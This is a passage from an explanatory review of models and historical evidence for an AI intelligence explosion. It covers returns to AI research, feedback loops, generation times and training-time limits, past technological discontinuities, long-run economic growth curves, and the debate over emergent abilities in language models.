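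The speed also depends on λ and β separately, because each doubling time depends on the difference between them rather than their ratio. Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. With the same r but λ at 0.6, reaching that speed would take about three years. Their value of λ is surprising because it implies that twice as many researchers make progress more than twice as fast. Ord takes λ to be at most 1 because researchers duplicate work. If the lower values are right, progress would accelerate more slowly even if the estimate of r is correct.

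*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) adds two factors that slow the process further. One is compute for experiments. The paper's model holds this compute fixed while the AI workforce grows and gives it half the weight in research, so doubling the workforce helps less than λ alone implies.

The other is a ceiling on how good software can get. In their model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, their central guess, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the ceiling. Progress accelerates until then and slows down afterwards. They admit that their estimate of the ceiling involves a good deal of guesswork, which matters a lot because a distant ceiling gives progress much longer to accelerate.

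### The jump when automation arrives

The discussion so far covers progress after AI has taken over the research. The transition could also speed up progress, because AI equivalent to millions of researchers would join the thousands of human ones. This one-time gain is separate from r, though people often confuse the two.

Davidson and Houlden estimate the gain by supposing that an AI company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much labour but makes progress only about 15 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, because they duplicate some work and all share the same compute for experiments. Thinking 30 times as fast helps more, by a factor of 5.5, because it creates no duplication. After comparing this result with other methods, including surveys of AI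 researchers, they settle on a median gain of 8, with a range of 2 to 32.

With a gain that large, progress could be very rapid even if r were below 1. In the slowest case in the table, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 11% longer than the last. If automation initially makes progress eight times as fast, the first doubling takes about three weeks instead of six months. Software then doubles nearly ten times in the first year, which would have taken almost five years at the old pace. Progress slows to its former speed only after four years and twenty doublings. A large enough initial gain could therefore meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion for a while, without any self-sustaining acceleration.

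The gain would probably not arrive all at once, because AI systems that can do only part of the research will come first and make some of the easier improvements. Davidson and Houlden accept that their main model overstates the explosion for this reason. When they let the speedup build up gradually instead, they reach broadly the same conclusion, that progress over a year would probably be more than three times as fast, but probably not more than ten times.

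### Efficiency and intelligence

Substituting C · A for L assumes that a twofold improvement in algorithms is worth twice as many researchers. That is reasonable if the improvement lets finished models run on less compute. But the historical estimates of r mostly use training efficiency, and more efficient training produces a more capable model instead of more copies of the same one. Nobody knows how many extra copies a given gain in capability is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the two are proportional and call this questionable.

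The assumption could be too cautious, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. Ord points out that the model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, since its AI systems become more numerous but no cleverer. He regards the model as a lower bound, because the systems could also work on improving their own intelligence whenever that was more useful.

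The model may also be too optimistic. Economists have mostly tested it on growth of a few percent a year, and the same equation may not hold when a workforce doubles every few weeks. Some problems have to be solved in order, however many researchers are available, yet the model implies that infinite labour would produce infinite progress.

Its prediction of singular growth whenever r is above 1 also follows from the equation's form. Ord shows that if A · log(A) replaces the power of A, growth still accelerates but is no longer singular. This could happen if each researcher's contribution rose only with the logarithm of the total number of researchers. He concedes that few equations produce growth that is faster than exponential but not singular.

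### Loops with several links

The Jones model with copied researchers goes straight from full automation to a growing workforce, so it can't describe the present, when people and AI systems do research together. Cunningham and colleagues replace that single step with a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms faster. Each link in the loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop.

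Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 2%, and each 1% gain in capability raises the rate of algorithmic improvement by 0.3%. The loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. Progress accelerates if this exceeds β, so it accelerates when β is 0.5 but not when β is 0.75. Halving either link's effect halves the loop's strength to 0.3, which is too low for progress to accelerate at either value of β.

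To connect the loop to things that researchers can measure, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into a single quantity called research effort. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration then has three terms:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is r again. The other two terms are elasticities, and if their product is too small, progress doesn't accelerate even when r is above 1. With r at 1.2 and the elasticities at 0.3 and 2, the product of all three terms is 0.72, which is below 1, so progress doesn't accelerate. It does accelerate if the response of research effort to capability rises from 0.3 to about 0.42, which could happen while people still do part of the work.

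In the simpler model, full automation makes the last two terms multiply to exactly 1, because doubling efficiency doubles the workforce and research has no other input. The condition then reduces to r > 1. If research also needs experiments, and compute for them is fixed, the two terms may multiply to less than 1 even after full automation. In that case, an r only slightly above 1 would be too low to meet the condition.

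The condition can be used without a perfect measure of intelligence, because a different capability score would change each of the last two terms but not their product. Cunningham and colleagues find the response of research effort to capability the hardest of the three terms to measure, since it requires knowing how much more research gets done when a model becomes slightly better. They roughly estimate that the product of all three terms is currently below 1 but rising.

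Better algorithms make AI researchers cheaper to run as well as more capable, which creates a second loop whose strength adds to that of the first. If the loop through capability has a strength of 0.8 on this scale and the loop through cheaper copies adds 0.3, neither is enough alone, but together they are. Revenue that pays for more chips and data creates further, slower loops.

### Growth spurts

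A product above 1 today may not stay above 1 next year. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts in which the product falls as AI uses up the gains in the parts of the work it can improve.

Suppose training a model takes 100 units of compute, and AI can improve a process that uses 90 of them but not the process that uses the other 10. At first, a 1% improvement in the larger process lowers the total by almost 0.9%, so the feedback from AI improving AI is nearly at full strength. Once that process is ten times as efficient, it uses 9 units and the total is 19. Once it is a hundred times as efficient, it uses 0.9 units out of 10.9, and another 1% improvement lowers the total by less than 0.1%. The AI may still be making discoveries as quickly as ever, but they barely lower the total, and overall efficiency can never rise more than tenfold because the other process still uses 10 units.

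If algorithms usually become three times as efficient each year, a tenfold gain still equals about two years of progress. If it arrived within a few months, people inside the company might reasonably think that an intelligence explosion had begun, and the trend over those months would not prove them wrong. To judge whether they were right, they would need to know how much of the remaining work AI could improve.

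A spurt continues if AI learns to help with the rest of the process before the gains from the parts it already helps with run out. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent an explosion, as long as automation of both software and hardware research advances quickly enough. But they also say there is no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures, where testing an idea takes far more. If they are right, the first spurts would come from work that is easy to check.

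### Narrow and broad acceleration

Even an acceleration that didn't stall might stay narrow, because the loop requires only that AI gets better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which determines how much AI adds to the economy. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency depends only on narrow capability.

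Broad capability also accelerates if each percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency keeps raising it by the same percentage, but not if that benefit shrinks quickly enough. For example, suppose each doubling of efficiency speeds up algorithmic progress by 7%, as in the fastest case in the table, but a given percentage gain in efficiency then raises broad capability by 13% less than before. Algorithmic progress accelerates, while growth in broad capability slows by about 7% with each doubling. An AI company would then see its internal measures improve at an increasing rate even as improvement in its products slowed.

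Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automated AI research would produce something like this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. He expects an AI that improves itself in an isolated data centre to make rapid gains on benchmarks and appear to approach superintelligence, but gain little ability at anything the benchmarks don't measure.

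Reed starts from the claim that AI systems become good at what they can practise. Code is unusual because the text is the work, so a model trained on code learns from real examples of the task. For most other work, the training data contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He gives the example of the card game Dominion, which Claude can write about persuasively but doesn't play very well.

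Reed argues that even if automated researchers invented algorithms that learn from much less data, those algorithms wouldn't help where the relevant data doesn't exist. He doesn't think AI systems could simulate the missing data either, because they couldn't check a simulation of a task they didn't yet understand, and some information, such as how customers will respond to a new product, doesn't exist until someone offers them the product. He also cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. Automatic scores may be even less reliable in other fields, since work is comparatively easy to check in programming.

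Reed thinks superintelligence is possible but expects it to require years of deployment throughout the economy, because that is where AI systems would find the problems to practise on. This would give the rest of the world more warning than an intelligence explosion inside a data centre.

The best reply comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who suggest that a narrow system, while trying to raise its benchmark scores, might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples and keep updating themselves after release. Narrow progress could then quickly turn into broad progress. Such a system wouldn't need to know how to run a company before its release if it could learn the job faster than a person can.

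Reed doubts that AI researchers could develop such a method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This is plausible, but he may be asking for more than they need. Researchers could test how fast a model learns by giving it unfamiliar games, programming languages or branches of mathematics, where results are easy to check. Only a trial could show whether a method that worked there would also work for negotiating a contract. AI companies also already sell their models to customers in many industries, who could supply some of the missing experience if they agreed to share it.

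His argument is strongest where results arrive slowly or depend on other people's choices, and weaker for fields with quick and reliable tests, where a narrow acceleration could still bring large advances. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to cover software, mathematics and perhaps computational chemistry, so AI might solve famous mathematical problems and help design new materials while improving only slowly at messier work.

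## How long each round of improvement takes

AI improves in rounds. Researchers design a change, test it, train a model that includes it and put that model to work before the change can help with the next one. Growth models usually treat improvement as continuous, so in these models an AI researcher becomes more productive the moment someone finds a better algorithm. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that it determines whether growth can be singular.

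### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In a continuous model, the rate of improvement depends only on the current level of capability, so dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the length of the whole climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

Growth is singular if this total is finite, as it is when f(A) is A raised to any power above 1, such as A^1.1. When f(A) is A · log(A), the total is infinite, and the solution is a double exponential, A₀^(e^t), in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. If the exponent doubles every year, A is squared every year.

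The table compares the two kinds of growth, with constants chosen so that both start at 2 and reach 4 after a year.

| Year | Rate A · log(A) | Rate A^1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4.3 billion | 118 |
| 10 | a number with 309 digits | about 130,000 |
| 14 | a number with 4,933 digits | about 2.2 trillion |
| 15 | a number with 9,865 digits | infinite since late in year 15 |

The singular curve stays far behind the other for almost fifteen years and overtakes it only in the last fraction of a second. So knowing whether growth is singular is of little help in working out how fast it is over any period people would live through.

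A small change to the equation can also switch growth from one kind to the other. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, got a double exponential from almost the same equation, then found that squaring the logarithm was enough to bring the infinity back. According to Ord, the inventor Ray Kurzweil thought the version with the unsquared logarithm more plausible, because he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

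### The singularity theorem

Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also comes in rounds. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. A continuous model is good enough there because the steps are so short, whereas a step in AI development can last months or years.

Ord writes Tₙ for the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ for the gain in capability that it brings. His theorem holds that capability reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when both of these are true:

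- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so the total is still finite after any finite number of rounds. To reach infinite capability by a certain date, a system has to complete infinitely many rounds before then, which is possible only if the rounds' lengths add up to a finite time. The gains must also add up to infinity, or capability would approach some fixed level.

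Capability can grow without limit in a finite time only if the rounds get shorter. If every round takes a year, a decade has only ten rounds, and ten finite gains make a finite total, however large each one is. If the rounds shorten fast enough, the total will grow without limit within the decade, even if each round adds only 1.

Ord illustrates the theorem with two extreme cases, which also show that it has little to do with speed. In the first, the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on. Each round multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, just over two years in, it has 620 digits. But the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity, so this growth is not singular. In the second case, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This growth is singular and reaches infinity after about a century, but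 after fifty years A has risen by only about 70. For anyone worried about dangerous AI, the first case is much more alarming.

Generation time also differs from doubling time, which depends on both the length of each round and the size of its gains. A loop that doubles capability every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds. If rounds stay a year long but the gains keep growing, the doubling time can shrink towards zero without capability ever reaching infinity in a finite time.

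### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

The idea that each round of improvement would be shorter than the last goes back at least to Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that it would halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. Spending on AI would enlarge the artificial workforce, which would make computing cheaper, so the same money would buy still more workers.

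If a year's spending could initially buy as much research capacity as the whole human field, Solomonoff's equations reached infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending they took 11.11 years, and with a hundredth they took 21.51. Like Ord, he didn't expect a real infinity, but he thought the artificial workforce could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of the middle case.

Ord tells a simpler version. Computing speed first doubles in two years. The artificial researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to four years, by which time computing speed is infinite.

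Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. The first five rounds last 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, as before. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but it and every later round take a month.

| End of year | Speed without a floor | Speed with a one-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times the original | 2 times |
| 3 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 4 | infinite | 64 times |
| 5 | – | about 260,000 times |
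| 6 | – | about a billion times |

With the one-month floor, growth stops accelerating after 46.5 months and becomes an ordinary exponential that multiplies speed by 4,096 every year. A six-month floor would limit this to a factor of four, and any floor keeps speed from becoming infinite. Until month 46.5, growth is the same with and without the one-month floor, so nobody could tell the two versions apart from the growth so far.

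Rounds don't have to halve in length for the original result to hold. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) supposed that computing power grows with the world's knowledge and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power. If power is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. If each computer's power and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, total power grows as the square of knowledge, which produces a singularity. In terms of rounds, the total time is finite if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast. With n² and a first round of two years, all the rounds would fit into a little over three years.

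Both models assume that hardware keeps improving at the same pace per unit of research. But as Ord notes, this progress has needed ever more researchers and money, and a new generation of chips takes time to manufacture however quickly someone designs it.

### What sets the floor

The loops that could improve AI run at very different speeds. Ord puts the design of better scaffolds, the tools and code around a model, at seconds, and the design of better pretraining, the long first stage of training, at months. A successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades. (Building the factories would add to that.)

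If the fastest loop could keep producing improvements on its own, the minimum time per round would be very short. Ord doubts that it could. An agent that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold may find some improvements, but the model inside stays the same, so the gains probably run out quickly. To keep improving, the agent would need to wait for a slower loop to produce a better model.

The time it takes to train a new model is an obvious limit on how fast each round can go. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson suggest that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, for example, it could cut the length of a training run to a third and use the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. If each run takes a fixed fraction k of the time of the last one, the total time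 for any number of runs stays below the length of the first run divided by 1 − k. Starting from a two-month run, that limit is 20 months if each run is 10% shorter than the last, and 8 months if each is 25% shorter.

Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. They also point out that companies can partly choose how long a training run takes. When progress is fast, a model that takes months to train is out of date by the time it is finished, so companies would have good reason to accept shorter runs. But efficiency gains used to shorten training don't make the model any better, and Eth and Davidson accept that the gains might not be large enough to do both.

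Davidson estimated how much retraining would slow the acceleration in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note for the think tank Forethought. His median guess was that, without retraining, software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. Retraining raises this to six, because one extra doubling has to go into halving the training time. The effect is small, since each doubling then takes 11% less time than the last instead of 13%. In a very aggressive scenario, where the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, retraining raises the number from one to two and makes a big difference. These estimates assume that a company can finish a training run sooner by spreading it over more chips. If it can't, the delay could be much longer.

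His spreadsheet model gave longer delays. It starts when AI takes over the research, with software already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025, and calculates how many months pass before software becomes infinitely good.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
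| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The two calculations differ because the first assumes that companies shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, while in the spreadsheet the runs are still long when full automation arrives. So if full automation arrived suddenly, the explosion after it would be slower, at least in this respect. The spreadsheet also sets no minimum length for a training run. If the minimum were, say, a week, the figures would hold only until runs got that short, and growth after that would be steady instead of infinite.

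The need for better data may also lengthen each round. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that companies now get high-quality data from existing human work, but that to improve beyond human level, AI systems would have to produce better data than any that exists. The paper predicts that this will slow progress but not stop it, partly because training on tasks with checkable answers can already produce superhuman-quality data.

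### Where acceleration ends

Ord thinks a minimum length for each round is particularly likely, and sketches how an explosion might unfold under that limit. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once rounds reach that minimum, growth is exponential again but much faster, provided each round still improves capability by the same percentage. If each round added only a fixed amount, progress would become linear. Eventually capability nears some ceiling and levels off.

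The ceiling may be well below perfect intelligence. Silicon chips or neural networks may have limits well below what physics allows, training data may lack information that nobody has written down, and the first system in the chain may have flaws that its successors can't fix. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels.

Measurements of AI progress may not show which path it is on. Ord imagines a capability score that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern held, the score would rise about 310-fold in a year. In the standard power-law model, rising growth rates imply that capability will reach infinity in a finite time, but this pattern could continue forever without doing so. Whether growth is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time, depends on all future gains and generation times, so no finite stretch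 of data can settle the question without strong assumptions about the rest. Ord still counts accelerating returns as some evidence for an explosion, and would also look at how far and how quickly generation times can fall.

### The problem of scale

Whether AI is improving exponentially depends partly on the units. On chess's Elo rating scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly on that scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 78% a year. Both descriptions are correct, and nothing about chess makes one of them the real measure of skill.

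General intelligence is even harder to quantify, because researchers don't agree on what to measure, let alone on what would count as twice as much of it. Some want to add up abilities across many tasks. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Ord cites, argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new tasks.

Singular growth, which reaches infinity by a finite date, is less sensitive to the choice of measure. If a quantity goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm, so switching between the two can't create or remove a singularity. But switching can do so when one measure has a best possible value and the other can grow without limit. Suppose an AI's error rate falls steadily from 10% to 8%, 6%, 4%, 2% and finally zero. The average number of tasks per error then rises from 10 to 12.5, 16.7, 25, 50 and infinity, although the AI has only become perfectly reliable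 at one kind of task.

METR's time horizon is a measure of roughly the second kind. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the sort of computer work that METR tests. The system, he says, might still be poor at learning from a few examples or having original ideas. Some of the recent speed-up in time horizons could therefore come from error rates approaching zero, without a matching speed-up in general ability.

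Generation time avoids this difficulty because a round takes the same number of months however intelligence is measured. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

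## How often technologies have jumped in the past

Whether a growth model produces an explosion depends on numbers that nobody has measured well, so some researchers have instead studied how often other technologies have jumped. The largest such study is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace and colleagues expanded until 2020. They collected developments that they or others suspected were abrupt, such as the cotton gin and penicillin, and looked for historical data on related measures. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas.

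The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. At the old rate those 200 units would have taken 100 years, so the invention came 95 years early. A jump of at least 100 years counts as large. It also counts as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new point.

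*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends and identifies ten events that produced large, robust jumps, plus 53 that produced smaller or less certain ones. Twelve of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump. The paper estimates that these jumps occurred about once per trend per thousand years on average, although they made up 14% of all the progress in the data.

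### Bombs, aeroplanes and missiles

Over roughly a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful, which AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* counts as some seven thousand years of progress. But explosive power did not clearly become any cheaper. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. An early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 with development costs included. (The figure for TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, so the true gap was smaller.)

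AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements and find many small ones. The atomic bomb is imperfect support for this idea, because governments cared about more than cost-effectiveness. They also wanted to be able to destroy a city with one aircraft, and the bomb brought an enormous change in that ability.

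AI Impacts attributes the leap in explosive power that came with nuclear weapons mainly to the huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that Yudkowsky compares AI to a different jump, the start of a chain reaction in a reactor.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how gradual improvement can produce a jump. John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours, at around four times the average speed of the fastest liner. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach 30 miles an hour, about as fast as the record-holding liner of 1909, but early aeroplanes could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes became faster over the next sixteen years, but none could cover the necessary 1,600 miles until 1919, so the transatlantic record reflected all those gains in speed at once.

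The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, was bound to bring a jump in speed. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must reach about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic, so any missile that made it across would beat the aircraft record by hundreds of years of progress. Grace notes that someone who had watched rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could have predicted this. Full automation of AI R&D may be a similar threshold, but forecasters knew the speed a missile needed, whereas nobody knows how reliable or broadly skilled an AI must be to automate the work.

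### Applying the numbers to AI

AI Impacts chose trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats the frequency of jumps it found as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately looked at 50 technologies, found 12 big jumps, and guessed that a third of them would still count as big jumps after closer study. That would be 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8%, compared with 32% of the trends in the AI Impacts sample.

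The count also depends on which measures the researchers picked and how they extended each trend. Four of the ten large, robust jumps came from three measures of speed across the Atlantic. The *Great Eastern*, a Victorian steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth had been accelerating, as the Royal Navy's records suggest. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects that people can explain away historical jumps by choosing the measure and period that suit their argument.

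A bigger problem for AI is that measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate makes them easy to find in slow trends and almost impossible to find in fast ones. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a ten-year jump would be a ten-billion-fold improvement. A sudden hundredfold improvement would be alarming, but it would equal only two years of progress and would not be counted in the study. The rarity of hundred-year jumps is therefore weak evidence that AI won't improve suddenly.

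The rate of progress changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, a new material in 1987 put the record temperature for superconductivity 140 years ahead of its trend, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4. Part of this link is probably automatic, since the first result at a faster pace will look like a jump from the old trend. If the sample is representative, lasting changes of pace are fairly common in technology, and most of the dispute about AI is about such a change.

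### Ten thousand years of growth

The world's population and economy have also changed pace. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained the acceleration with two assumptions. Each person has the same chance of inventing something that everyone can then use, so technology improves faster when there are more people. And for most of history, better technology led to more people instead of richer ones. Together they imply:

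growth rate of population = constant × population

Twice the population then grows at twice the percentage rate, so the population would become infinite at a finite date. In Kremer's data, which run from one million BC to 1990, each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year. This relationship gives a growth rate of 1.6% for the 1960 population of 3 billion, when the actual rate was about 2%. For today's population of more than 8 billion, it gives over 4%, but the actual rate is below 1%. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve in 1960 and announced, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

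Kremer also tested his theory without fitting a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. By 1500, the larger regions had the more advanced technology, in order of size, and the people of Flinders Island had long since died out. The technology of the four inhabited regions would match their order of size by chance only one time in 24. The result is suggestive, but the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals.

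*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before.

| Period | Output doubles every | Starts to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

If another transition raised the growth rate by a similar factor, the economy would double every week or two. That estimate is based on two economic transitions and a comparison with the evolution of animal brains. The industrial period has not yet reached the speed in the table, since world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. Hanson attributed the gap to a slow transition to industry that was still under way.

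World output can also be modeled as a single accelerating curve instead of a series of jumps. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted such a curve to data since 10,000 BC, adding random shocks to represent events like the Black Death. In the fitted model, output reaches infinity around 2047, give or take 16 years, and according to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives even odds of 30% annual growth by 2043. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the model loses accuracy beyond some point. He also reports that output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of what the model predicted from earlier data, and that growth since 1990 has been slower than it predicts.

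AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend. Rich economies grew fastest in the decades after the Second World War and have grown more slowly since the 1970s. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) finds that income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. Davidson's explanation is that richer people began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra inventors. If AI systems could do the inventing, extra output could produce extra inventors again. The recent slowdown is therefore good evidence against acceleration in an economy that depends on human researchers, but much weaker evidence about one that doesn't.

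### Garfinkel's criticism of the old data

Ben Garfinkel doubts that the long acceleration happened. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but argues that a one-off change explains the evidence at least as well as ten thousand years of acceleration. Most of the older figures are extremely unreliable. He traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Agreement between datasets is weak evidence of accuracy because their compilers borrowed heavily from the same sources, as What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) explains.

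Fairly small errors in population estimates can reverse the result. Kremer's table has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. Growth averages 0.037% a year in the first period and 0.061% in the second, so it accelerates. But if the population in the year 1 was 255 million, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth slows.

Christiano replied that this removes only one piece of evidence. He argued that growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, a period with better data, and that a single accelerating curve needs fewer adjustable numbers than several separate periods of growth. Roodman, in his own reply to Garfinkel, argued that the growth rate needn't rise in proportion to the size of the economy for output to reach infinity in a finite time. He estimates that each doubling of output has raised the growth rate by a little under half. He conceded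 that the acceleration may have come in episodes, but pointed out that Hanson's episodes also lead to an explosion.

Garfinkel's criticism is a strong reason not to use these curves to predict when an explosion will happen. It doesn't affect the more modest claim that economic growth has sped up enormously at least once, by more than anyone would have expected from earlier data.

### Human evolution as a precedent

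Yudkowsky takes his precedent from biology. Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same structure, but only humans build rockets. The two lineages split several million years ago, after brains had already been evolving for hundreds of millions of years. He concludes that gains in intelligence did not become harder and harder to evolve, and that modest changes to a mind can greatly increase its power.

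Christiano replies that evolution, unlike AI developers, wasn't selecting for technology, so easy improvements could go unused for millions of years. He accepts that if evolution had been selecting for technological skill all along, the human case would be real evidence for a sudden jump. His reply is therefore stronger for abilities that developers train and test, such as coding, than for those they find hard to measure, such as judging which research problems are worth pursuing.

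Human power also took a long time to appear. People had brains much like ours for much of the period between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, but by Kremer's figures the population grew so slowly over that period that it would have taken about 95,000 years to double. Tasmania's small, isolated population lost the ability to make bone tools. Larger brains evidently gave humans this power only when many people shared what they learned. AI may not face the same delay, because a new model starts with much of humanity's written knowledge and a company can copy it thousands of times.

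### Games and language models

AI's own history includes both smooth trends and apparent jumps. The rating of the best chess program rose steadily between 1984 and 2018, and Grace singles out a point in 2008 that was four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was also only a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend covered just two years. Individual systems can improve much faster than the best performance in their field. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero went from random play to beating a leading chess program after about four hours of training, but most of that improvement repeated progress that other programs had already made.

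Researchers have disputed whether the jumps in language models are real. Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), collected tasks on which small models did little better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. For example, small versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, while the largest got about 80% of the sums right. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

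Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from the scoring. One wrong digit made a whole sum count as wrong, just as one mistake ruins a 100-step task. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic scores rose gradually. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

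Later work has supported parts of both positions. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that on some tasks, models stayed at chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even under more gradual scoring. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that training small models directly on a task made the ability appear earlier, which in some cases let the researchers predict when it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

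A jump that comes from strict scoring can still matter, because many users need an answer that is completely right. Price can also turn steady progress into a sudden change. Suppose a company pays a person $60 to do a research task, while the cost of having an AI do it equally well halves each year, from $400 to $200, $100 and then $50. The company has no financial reason to use the AI until the cost reaches $50, when it has reason to use it for every such task. How suddenly a whole laboratory changes depends on how far apart these thresholds are for different tasks. If they are spread out, AI will take over the work over several years, but if many are close together, steady improvement could carry AI past them within months.

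## Estimates of diminishing returns and of limits on computing power

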